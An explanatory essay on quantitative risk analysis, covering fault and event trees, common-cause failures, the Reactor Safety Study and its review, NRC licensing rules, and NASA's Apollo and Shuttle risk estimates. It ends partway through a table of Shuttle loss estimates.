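# Quantitative risk analysis for new technologies: when its numbers inform decisions and when they are spurious

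## What is a quantitative risk analysis, and where does its number come from?

Quantitative risk analysis estimates how often a technical system will have a serious accident, and how that accident could happen. Engineers rely on it where too few accidents occur to find their frequency by counting. Its main users are the nuclear and space industries, which call it probabilistic risk assessment, but chemical plants and aircraft makers use it too. The analyst breaks a possible accident into steps, gives each step a probability, and combines the probabilities. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that a qualitative assessment can end in an adjective (the risk is "small"), whereas a quantitative one ends in computed probabilities and consequences. People outside the analysis tend to hear only the bottom-line number, which is the overall probability or frequency of disaster.

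The field's usual definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They wrote that an analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers fill a table in which each row describes one accident scenario (s) and gives its probability (p) and the damage it would do (x). They define risk as the whole table, the set of triplets (s, p, x).

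That rules out a popular shortcut, "risk is probability times consequence". The shortcut gives the same score to an accident that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years and one that kills a single person every year, but Kaplan and Garrick thought these were plainly different risks. They preferred to sort the rows by damage and plot how likely a loss of at least each size is. Because the analyst is never sure that this curve is right, they asked for a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. They wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept", and most of the trouble with risk numbers comes from using one anyway.

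### Five steps

Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, describes how analysts fill in the table. The author, an MIT engineer who sat on the US nuclear regulator's advisory committee on reactor safety, gives five steps:

1. Define the undesired end states, such as harm to the public or the loss of a crew.
2. For each end state, list the disturbances to normal operation that could lead there if nothing stopped them. These are the initiating events.
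3. Use event trees and fault trees to trace the sequences that run from an initiating event to an end state. Hardware failures, human errors, fires and natural phenomena all belong in them.
4. Estimate the probability of each sequence from past experience and expert judgement.
5. Rank the sequences by how often the analyst expects them.

Older safety engineering starts with the failure of a part, traces the consequences upward, and adds a spare or a wider margin wherever they look unacceptable, without estimating how much this reduces the risk. Quantitative risk analysis starts with the disaster and works down, which forces the analyst to consider combinations of failures, often thousands of them, that anyone would miss by examining one part at a time. Apostolakis says that nobody should use the results in a decision until independent experts have reviewed them.

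### A blackout, worked through

An imaginary plant needs electricity to stay safe. It loses grid power 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. It has two backup generators, either of which can carry the load, and each fails to start 1 time in 100.

An event tree starts from a disturbance and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Here the disturbance is the loss of grid power, and the tree has three paths.

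| Path | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A starts | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| A fails, generator B starts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| A fails, B fails: blackout | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The last path comes out at one blackout in 100,000 years.

A fault tree starts from a failure, in this case "no backup power", and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Logical symbols called gates join the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough, and when the probabilities are small the analyst can add them, ignoring the tiny chance that two independent inputs both happen. If a generator fails to start because of a flat battery on 4 demands in 1,000, a blocked fuel line on 3 and a worn part on 3, an OR gate gives the 1 in 100. Under an AND gate, every input must happen, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities.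 The plant loses its backup only if both generators fail, so an AND gate joins them and gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Analysts normally use the two diagrams together, with fault trees supplying the probabilities at the branches of an event tree.

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. In practice, backup generators tend to come from the same factory, burn fuel from the same delivery and be serviced by the same technicians. Bad fuel in both tanks or a mistake in the maintenance manual could therefore disable both generators. A single event that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure.

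Suppose a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause of this kind. Then such a cause makes both generators fail together on 1 demand in 1,000 (a tenth of 1 in 100). The remaining failures, 9 in 1,000 for each generator, coincide by chance on 0.009 × 0.009 of demands, or about 8 in 100,000. The total is 1.08 in 1,000, and with grid power failing once a decade, the plant blacks out about once in 9,000 years.

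Each generator still fails one time in a hundred, but changing only the assumption about dependence raises the calculated frequency of a blackout more than tenfold.

The same arithmetic shows what a third generator would buy, if the shared cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two generators: one blackout in | Three generators: one blackout in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years | 10 million years |
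| 1% | about 50,000 years | about 99,000 years |
| 10% | about 9,000 years | about 10,000 years |

The extra machine makes the plant a hundred times safer in the calculation if the machines fail independently, but it makes almost no difference if a tenth of failures affect all of them at once.

American reactors have a much better record than the imaginary plant, but shared causes still account for most of the chance that both generators fail. According to figures in Degonish (2026), *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, an emergency diesel generator fails to start about 2.2 times in 1,000. Fewer than 1% of failure events disable both generators in a pair. Yet a shared failure, at about 1.9 in 100,000 demands, is four times as likely as two separate failures at the same moment.

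The benefit of extra machines shrinks in practice too. In fault trees for 93 US reactors, Ma (2025), in *System Study*, found that emergency power fails to start on average 9.2 times in 10,000 demands at plants where one of two sources is enough. Where one of three is enough the figure is 3.9, and with four or more it is 2.6. Independent generators would have cut the risk several hundredfold at each step. (The comparison is rough, since the plants differ in other ways and the trees also contain circuit breakers, electrical buses and maintenance outages.)

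### Where the inputs come from

The best inputs are counts of past events. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024), from the Idaho National Laboratory, which keeps failure data for the US regulator, estimates how often reactors lose grid power. Faults in the switchyard, the equipment that connects a plant to the grid, caused nine losses in about 1,362 reactor-years of operation. A standard statistical correction adds half an event, which gives a rate of 0.007 per reactor-year. The rate for all causes is about 0.024 per reactor-year while the reactor is running, or once in 42 years, so the 0.1 in the worked example is pessimistic by a factor of four. Some of the losses were also dependent, since 13 of the 43 between 2009 and 2023 came from six incidents that each affected more than one reactor at a site.

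Scheduled tests provide further evidence, because a failed test counts as a failure even if nobody needed the generator that day. Degonish compared plants that test all their generators together with plants that test them in turn. For the same failure records, the estimated chance of a shared failure to start varies between 1.3 and 3.2 in 100,000, depending on which testing pattern the analyst assumes.

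Those records contain fewer events than the decimals suggest. The estimate for shared failures to start is based on one event, which the database attributes to an inadequate procedure, and roughly 145 independent failures. Analysts combine such a small count with a prior, a starting estimate from a broader class of equipment, so the choice of prior affects the result. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, compared a general prior with priors specific to each type of component. The specific priors gave estimates for pumps and generators between 10% and 70% lower. New events are also becoming rarer. The national database gained 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020. The decline is good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make the estimates harder and harder to produce.

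When there are no records or tests, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from specialists. Careful analysts ask for ranges as well as single values, and check the specialists against questions with known answers to see whether the answers they are "90% sure" of are right about 90% of the time. The resulting figure goes into the tree and is multiplied just like one counted from records, so readers can't tell from the final number which inputs were expert judgements.

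### Chance, and doubt about the analysis

The result is uncertain in two ways. The first is chance variation, which the probabilities in the trees describe. Even if 1 in 100 is exactly the right failure rate, nobody knows whether the generator will start tonight. The second is model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the analysis itself is right. For example, the analyst may be wrong that a tenth of failures at the plant share a cause. There is a true fraction, and more evidence could settle what it is.

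In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls all such doubt "epistemic" and divides it by source. An input may have the wrong value (parameter uncertainty), the analysis may rest on wrong assumptions about how the plant behaves, or it may leave something out (completeness uncertainty). The NRC uses "model uncertainty" only for wrong assumptions, but the wider sense of the term is more useful for judging the final number, since any of these faults can make it wrong.

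Published error bars usually cover only part of this uncertainty. For reactors that need one of two power sources, Ma gives a 90% range for failure to start that runs from about 1 in 4 million to about 1 in 260, a factor of some 15,000. Some of the spread reflects real differences between plants, and the rest reflects doubt about the input values. The range does not allow for errors in the tree's structure. Weather caused a third of the grid losses that Johnson and Ma counted for 2009–2023, and a storm that brings down power lines might also flood a generator room. An analysis that multiplied the probabilities of grid loss and generator failure as if they were independent would be wrong, and generator testing would not reveal the error.

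Missing scenarios are even harder to account for. Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large analysis of this kind, objected that any list of accidents is finite and that the unlisted ones are those to fear. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a row to the table for "other" accidents. They would estimate its probability from the fact that no such accident has happened in all the years of operation so far (if one had, it would be on the list). This turns a rhetorical question into a quantitative one. But a short operating record provides only weak evidence, so the method works best for mature technologies and helps little with a machine that started up last year.

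Some contributors to risk have no agreed number. In 2003 Apostolakis listed several that the analyses of the day handled badly or not at all, including operators who make an accident worse by doing the wrong thing, software failures, and an organisation's safety culture. He praised analysts for declining to fill the software gap with failure rates from models with "dubious assumptions".

### What the number is for

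A spurious number is a risk figure that is more precise, or lower, than the evidence supports. The worked example can produce both kinds. The arithmetic for shared failures gives one blackout in 9,251 years, but reporting all four digits would be too precise because the calculation relies on a guess of "about a tenth". The round figure of one in 100,000 years is far lower than the evidence supports unless somebody has checked that the generators are independent.

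How much this matters depends on what the analysis is for. One use is to find weaknesses. Apostolakis describes how analysts studied a US Army chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah, while it was still under construction. They found that the largest risk to workers came from vapour that could build up and ignite in an airlock feeding one of the furnaces. Engineers added a vent, and the operators limited how long any item could stay in the airlock. They didn't need an exact frequency to decide this, only the knowledge that this scenario posed a much larger risk than the others. Apostolakis argues that the purpose of the method is to show how a system can fail and which failures matter most, "not to produce a set of numbers". He adds that experienced analysts grow more suspicious the lower the reported probabilities are.

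The other use is to state an overall risk, usually to show that it falls below some limit, and this requires much stronger evidence. Suppose a regulator allows the imaginary plant one blackout in 10,000 years. If 5% of generator failures share a cause, the plant blacks out about once in 17,000 years and passes, but at 10% it fails. An engineer who discovers that both generators draw on one fuel tank can install a second tank without knowing which percentage is right, but the regulator cannot rule on the plant without knowing it. The real records suggest that there may be very few events from which to estimate it.

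A claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A safety case may cite a risk analysis, but it can also rest on tests, design margins or physical barriers and contain no probabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn against substituting either for the other, and recommend that developers do the risk analysis first and use its results in the safety case. A safety case is meant to support a conclusion, not to list every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is.

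## What did nuclear regulators gain from risk numbers, and which numbers did they disown?

American regulators wanted an overall probability of disaster about twenty years before anyone had a workable way to calculate one. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was making plutonium for weapons in reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. Its safety advisers feared that a reactor there could run out of control and explode. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that proof that the chance was one in a million would have settled their concerns. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

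General Electric, the contractor that ran Hanford, tried to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 memorandum in which the company's head of statistics at the site proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, study each one separately, and combine the results, roughly as analysts do today. General Electric concluded eight months later that it couldn't get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff struggled to think of all the paths to failure, the failure records didn't suit the calculation, and none of the statisticians or engineers knew both statistics and reactors.

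### Estimates without a method

The AEC therefore relied on expert opinion. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory produced a study for Congress, WASH-740, of the worst accident it could construct, in which a reactor loses its coolant and then both the emergency cooling and the containment building fail. The laboratory estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts on how likely this was and reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". According to Bartel, some of the experts refused to give any number because doing so would support the idea that the probability could be known.

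Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse, and the AEC hoped that probabilities would put them in context. It obtained two estimates for a major accident:

- Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, worked from operating records and concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. This was a ceiling, and the records were too limited to support a much lower one, however safe the reactors were. But it was hardly reassuring, since a country with 1,000 reactors could then have two major accidents a year.
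- A "quasi-quantitative" estimate combined judgement, failure data and block diagrams of the plant's systems. It gave between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year, or one accident in somewhere between 100 million and 10 quadrillion years. (Bartel attributes this range to the contractor too, but Wellock describes it as a separate exercise.)

The upper end of one estimate is 20 trillion times the lower end of the other. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency never published the update. Bartel writes that the AEC already understood that much of the error came from the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

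The same difficulty came up in 1969, in an argument about whether reactors would shut down when they should. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, estimated that automatic shutdown systems fail about once in every thousand times they are needed. Most plants had an event every year that required a shutdown, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, so 1,000 reactors could produce one failed shutdown a year. Epler's figure allowed for shared causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

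General Electric, which by then sold reactors, put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, considered the figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Wellock doesn't explain how General Electric arrived at its figure, but five safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in 1,000 trillion demands if their failures were independent. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

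The dispute pushed the AEC's staff to write down an informal safety goal for the first time. The probability of a major accident should be no more than one in a million, and that of any single scenario no more than one in ten million. Nobody could verify that a reactor met the goal. Wellock notes that establishing a failure probability of one in ten million with any confidence would take generations of operating experience.

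### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1972 the AEC had political reasons to try again. Opponents of nuclear power were quoting WASH-740, a senator had asked to see its unpublished update, and a federal court had ordered the agency to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental statements. Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, though he asked himself whether they dared start "till we really know how". Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the AEC led nearly 60 people for three years to produce the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400.

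The team analysed two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. They were the first to combine event trees and fault trees into one method, which they used to find the sequences of failures that could melt the core. They then modelled how much radioactive material would escape in each case, how the weather would spread it, and how many people it would harm.

In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Wellock calls this "more judgment than method". The estimate matched what the commissioners expected to hear, and they let the full study go ahead. The August 1974 draft of the study put the probability of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost sixty times higher than the one in a million that regulators had long assumed. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors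 would have a meltdown about every 170 years.

The team also found that regulators had been worrying about the wrong accidents. Most safety work had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the largest contributors to the risk were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. A small leak requires a different response from a large one. When a big pipe breaks, the pressure in the reactor collapses, and automatic systems can flood the core with pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure. A small leak leaves the pressure too high for those pumps to push water in. The plant then needs high-pressure pumps, which deliver less water, and operators who understand what is happening.

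The team was also surprised to find that most meltdowns would do much less harm than people on either side of the argument had assumed, because the containment would usually keep most of the radioactive material in.

The AEC's leaders had wanted the study, above all, to prove to the public that reactors were safe. Commissioner James Ramey had pressed for a section comparing reactors with everyday risks, and this became the executive summary. When the final report came out in October 1975, the NRC said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. Such comparisons set well-measured risks, like plane crashes, beside a calculated risk with very wide uncertainty, without indicating the difference.

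### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall held hearings on the study in 1977 and told the NRC that many people thought it gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reached conclusions that both supporters and critics of the study could quote.

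They judged that the combination of fault trees and event trees was sound, and that the NRC should use it more widely. In a footnote, one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. For example, if reactors have run for a few hundred years in total without a meltdown, experience supports a claim of "less than one in a few hundred", and von Hippel didn't trust a calculation to establish a much lower probability.

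The reviewers would not say whether the overall probability was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them against each other. The treatment of common-cause failures probably made the estimate too low, and so did any accident missing from the trees. But the team had often chosen pessimistic values out of regulatory habit, and had made no allowance for operators who improvise.

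A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shown why this was hard to settle. It burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. An analyst who treated the safeguards as independent would have thought the loss of so many at once practically impossible. Yet the core didn't melt, because the operators made emergency repairs to the systems they needed, and no fault tree had included those repairs either.

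The reviewers were sure that the study's error bands were too narrow, in general greatly so, but they couldn't say by how much. They blamed thin data, the failure to quantify common causes, and statistical work that in places involved "the invention and use of wrong statistical methods". They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. They complained that the calculations were so hard to follow from beginning to end that proper peer review had been very difficult.

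Lewis and colleagues' advice on missing data applies well beyond reactors. Analysts without adequate data can still use the method to study how accidents could unfold, and they can sometimes put an upper or lower bound on a probability. They should then state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". The group advised against calculating absolute failure probabilities for parts of a plant unless there was enough data and the analyst could quantify the uncertainty. It allowed exceptions for bounds and when no better information existed, as long as the analyst qualified the result properly.

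In September 1978 they also criticised the NRC for making too little use of the study's best findings. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, human error and routine disturbances as important, but the agency gave them little priority in its research or regulation.

### What the NRC withdrew in 1979

The NRC accepted the review. In the policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk "as reliable". In the same statement, it supported wider use of risk analysis in regulation. It also instructed its staff on which uses were still allowed.

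| Use of the study's numbers or methods | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Comparing reactors with other risks | Only with a warning about the wide uncertainty |
| Ranking possible accidents by importance | Yes, if thin data don't invalidate the comparison |
| Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Yes, taking account of the Lewis criticisms |
| Giving an absolute failure probability for part of a plant | Only with adequate data, and with either quantified uncertainty or a conservative analysis |
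| Serving as the main basis for a regulatory decision | No |
| Licensing a particular site from the model of health effects | No, until the model was refined and tested |

In any comparison with other risks, the staff also had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience", which was essentially the caveat in von Hippel's footnote.

A ranking is more trustworthy than a total because some errors don't change it. If poor data make every frequency in the analysis ten times too low, the total is ten times too low but the order is still right. An error that affects some accidents much more than others, such as underestimating fires, can make the ranking wrong too, and the reviewers suspected that this had happened. Even then, a wrong ranking often does less harm than a wrong total, because an engineer who fixes the second most important weakness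 first has still made the plant safer.

Newspapers reported that the NRC had disowned its study, and mostly missed the distinction between the method and the number. Even inside the agency, the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff", one official later recalled. *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock's short history for the NRC's website, describes risk analysis as dead for two months after the decision.

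### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps also failed to deliver water, all because of one unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped through it for hours, and the operators, misreading their instruments, turned off pumps that the core needed.

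This was a small leak made worse by human error. Rasmussen's team had ranked that type of accident near the top, and Lewis and colleagues had accused the NRC of neglecting it. The containment held in most of the radioactive material, as the team had expected. But the team had not predicted this particular accident. Their trees contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and switched off the pumps, and the pressurised-water plant they had studied, Surry, had different steam generators from those at the plant that melted.

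So Three Mile Island supported the ranking but did not make the overall figure more credible (whether meltdowns have been as frequent as the study implied is a separate question). The ranking was enough to persuade the official commissions that investigated the accident to call for more risk analysis. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. Wellock thinks it helped that nobody still expected the method to prove reactors the safest of all technologies.

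The nuclear industry replied that the official numbers were too pessimistic. Its own research programme, which ran from 1981 to 1984, concluded that severe accidents were extremely improbable, that they would release much less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated, and that the danger to the public was therefore much smaller. The industry had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to head off new rules on severe accidents, but the claim had some basis. In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a new analysis of five plants that drew on fifteen more years of research and operating data. Its results were similar to those of the 1975 study but showed safer plants. Some of the improvement may have been real, since regulators had applied lessons from that study after Three Mile Island, so the lower figures don't prove that the original estimate was too high.

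Robert Budnitz, one of the seven members of the Lewis group, also came to think well of the disowned numbers. In a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, he judged that the frequencies were "more or less right" and that the team had missed no important accident sequence. This doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong in 1978 to decline to say whether the estimate was high or low. Nobody could tell at the time, and an estimate can turn out roughly right even if there was too little evidence for it when it was made.

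### From a finding to a rule

The study's clearest physical result concerns "station blackout", the accident in the imaginary plant example, where grid power fails and the backup generators don't start. Rasmussen's team identified it as an important route to a melted core. In 1988, thirteen years after the study, the NRC issued a rule requiring every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a set period and recover from it. As with the airlock at the Utah incinerator, it was enough to know that blackouts were among the larger contributors to the risk.

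Levine compared the study with the regulations then in force and found some stricter than the risk justified and others too lax. The large pipe rupture that had dominated safety design mattered less than people had supposed.

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using risk analysis in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data could support it. The analysis was to complement the older approach and support "defence in depth", which means providing several different layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. Regulators call decisions made this way "risk-informed", as distinct from "risk-based" decisions, which a low enough risk estimate would settle by itself. In 1998 the NRC issued guidance on applying this approach to changes at existing plants.

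The NRC's outside expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, has defended this distinction. In *Final Letter on Draft 10 CFR Part 53 Rulemaking Language* (2022), the committee wrote that findings of "adequate protection", the legal standard for a licence, had historically rested on the whole body of regulations and guidance "and not on simple quantitative criteria".

Numbers have nevertheless become more important for plants with long records. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let owners make some plant changes without its prior approval, based partly on the calculated effect on core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. A change would have to add less than one accident per two million reactor-years (5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year) and keep the plant's total below one per 10,000 reactor-years. The owner would also have to preserve safety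 margins and defence in depth.

A limit like this depends on the absolute values. If an analysis makes every frequency ten times too low, the calculated increase is also ten times too low, and a change that should fail can pass. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the advisory committee acknowledged doubts about the quality of the analyses, but thought that decades of peer review at existing plants showed they were manageable. It was more concerned that the draft guidance covered the acceptable frequencies in detail but included little on how an owner should judge margins or defence in depth. Assessing these takes considerable judgement, which NRC staff currently check, so the committee recommended that early audits concentrate on them.

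### Reactors without a record

That defence isn't available for a new kind of reactor. Companies are seeking licences for designs cooled by liquid sodium, molten salt or gas. Few such reactors have ever operated, and there is no equivalent of the national database of failed pumps and diesel generators. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework that would suit any reactor technology. The NRC finalised that framework, called Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year ahead of the legal deadline, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). It took effect on 29 April. It is optional, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, so companies can still apply under the older rules.

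The proposed rule would have required a full probabilistic risk assessment covering all hazards. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, asked the NRC to require only a "risk evaluation", so that applicants could choose from a wider range of methods. The final text is closer to the group's request. It requires every plant to have a probabilistic risk assessment, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two (eCFR, *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, as shown in July 2026).

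Under the rule, the applicant uses the analysis to help choose which accidents the design must be able to handle, to sort equipment by its importance for safety, and to check whether there is enough defence in depth. These are all ways of finding and ranking weaknesses, which the 1979 instructions still allowed. The owner must update the analysis at least every five years for as long as the plant operates.

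For one class of accidents, the rule requires applicants to demonstrate safety without considering how often the accidents might happen. The applicant must choose a set of these "design-basis accidents" and show, using conservative assumptions, that the plant reaches a safe and stable state even if only its safety-grade equipment and certain human actions are available.

For the remaining accidents, the applicant must calculate the risk to the public, but the rule sets no limit on it. eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires defence in depth and results that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. One commenter on the draft objected that a rule without an acceptable accident frequency is arbitrary and would cost applicants money. The NRC (2026) replied that applicants must themselves define criteria for each event or category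 of events. Responding to a different comment, on radiation doses, it wrote that its assurance of safety "does not rest on a single element". Applicants might reasonably want to know the limit before designing a reactor, but a fixed limit would also have given them a target to calculate towards, with few data to show whether they had met it.

The advisory committee, which had been reviewing drafts since 2020, worried more about the list of accidents than about the final number. In *Preliminary Proposed Rule Language for 10 CFR Part 53* (2021), it agreed that a simple, low-hazard reactor doesn't need an elaborate analysis. Its designers can put rough upper bounds on the likelihood and harm of each accident, but they still have to search thoroughly for possible accidents. The committee warned that an incomplete search will always underestimate the risk, "possibly to a catastrophic degree".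 A rough bound that errs on the high side makes the estimate too pessimistic, whereas a missing accident adds nothing to the total, so the result doesn't show that it was left out.

The committee therefore asked for a systematic search for possible accidents that starts without preconceptions. NRC draft guidance from 2022 adopted this approach, with designers starting from a "blank sheet of paper" rather than the standard list of accidents for water-cooled reactors. The committee also wanted a way to license prototypes, with extra testing and monitoring, where knowledge is incomplete. After reviewing several applications, it added in *Lessons Learned from ACRS Reviews of New Reactor Applications* (2026) that designers should leave ample safety margins to make up for missing operating experience, and that some safety features can only be confirmed by experiment once the plant starts up. It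 was also unhappy that some applicants were changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough technical justification.

The NRC has since moved towards firmer numbers outside Part 53. In July 2026 it proposed amending its older rules, with draft guidance that sorts accidents by how often the initiating event happens. Events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years get a fully conservative analysis. Events rarer than that, but expected at least once in a million reactor-years, get a more realistic one. Rarer events count as "non-credible", and the applicant can normally ignore them. The thresholds apply to the upper end of the uncertainty range, which is a real safeguard when records exist. For a fault in a coolant system that nobody has operated, the upper end has to come from models and judgement.

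The committee called the approach viable but had reservations about using it for new designs. The draft guidance treats compliance with the older rules as proof of adequate defence in depth. Those rules include protections, such as those against station blackout and failed shutdowns, that regulators added because of what they had learned from water-cooled reactors. The committee doubted that these protections would be enough for a reactor with different weaknesses, and suggested that such designs need a separate assessment.

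Robert Martin, a committee member, had already raised a problem with frequency cut-offs in a personal comment attached to the March 2026 letter. The committee did not adopt the comment. Martin accepts that analysts may screen out events at the start if they explain why, but objects to deleting accident sequences from the final total merely because each one is rare, since many rare sequences can add up. If forty sequences each happened once in two million years on average, all of them would fall below a cut-off of once in a million years, but one of the forty would happen every 50,000 years on average.

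## What did spaceflight and civil aviation learn about risk numbers?

NASA had fault trees, the main tool of quantitative risk analysis, about a decade before Rasmussen's team applied them to reactors. Engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs developed the method around 1960 to study launch systems for nuclear weapons, and NASA tried it on Apollo, its programme to land astronauts on the Moon. Boyer (2018), a NASA risk analyst, recounts that the agency believed the resulting risk estimates were too high and abandoned the method. NASA returned to it only after the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

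### Apollo's discouraging estimates

The best-known Apollo figure is a "less than 5 percent" chance of success. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, attributes the figure to a NASA analysis and reports that the agency's administrator stopped such work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Jones is repeating an older account that seems thinly documented. NASA's own guide to risk analysis introduces the story with "Legend has it" and mentions only a calculation "of some sort".

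A better explanation for why the early estimates came out so badly, given in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), is that the analysts didn't know how often each subsystem would fail, so they entered cautiously high failure rates instead of their best estimates with a range around them. The effect of this caution compounds across parts. If a mission needs 300 parts to work and each works 99.9% of the time, all 300 work on 74% of missions. An analyst who cautiously enters 99% for each part gets 5%.

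Nine crews flew to the Moon and all nine came home (Apollo 13's only narrowly), so everyone could see that the estimates were too pessimistic. Paté-Cornell and Dillon think this discredited the method along with the numbers. Cautious inputs are fine in a calculation that only has to show that a risk is below some limit, but they mislead people who read the result as the risk the analyst expects.

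NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, a form of the older safety engineering that examines a system part by part for the worst effect each failure could have. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave Apollo engineers guidelines for it. *Apollo Experience Report* (Rice, 1975) describes the safety work that NASA built up after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967. Safety staff followed every hazard until somebody corrected it or managers accepted it, with the reasons in writing. They also drew fault trees to find hazards where subsystems met. Before the Apollo 9 spacewalk, they listed ten events of the most serious kind, such as the astronaut coming loose from the spacecraft, and wrote a lengthy argument that each was improbable. None of the ten events happened during the spacewalk.

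This approach doesn't show which hazards matter most. On the Shuttle, a part went into the top category, "Criticality 1", if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle, even if that failure was very unlikely. A set of backups likely to fail together could be more dangerous and still rank lower. When NASA and its contractors reviewed the Shuttle's critical items list after Challenger, it grew from 2,369 items to 4,686. A list that long does little to help a manager who can fix only ten items choose among them.

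### The Shuttle's many numbers

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a single flight differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

| Who made the estimate, and when | Chance of loss per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | Confidence in the design |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 | Judgement |
| Independent analysts, for the 1989 Galileo launch | 1 in 78 (median, ascent only) | Quantitative risk analysis |
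| A NASA contractor, 1995 | 1 in 230 to 1 in 76 | First analysis of a whole mission |
| NASA, 1998 | 1 in 254 | Risk analysis of limited scope |
| NASA, 2009 | 1 in 85 (range 1 in 123 to 1 in 59) | Much fuller analysis |
| NASA, 2011, for the first 25 flights | About 1 in 10 | The full model, with hindsight |
| Flight record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 | Count |

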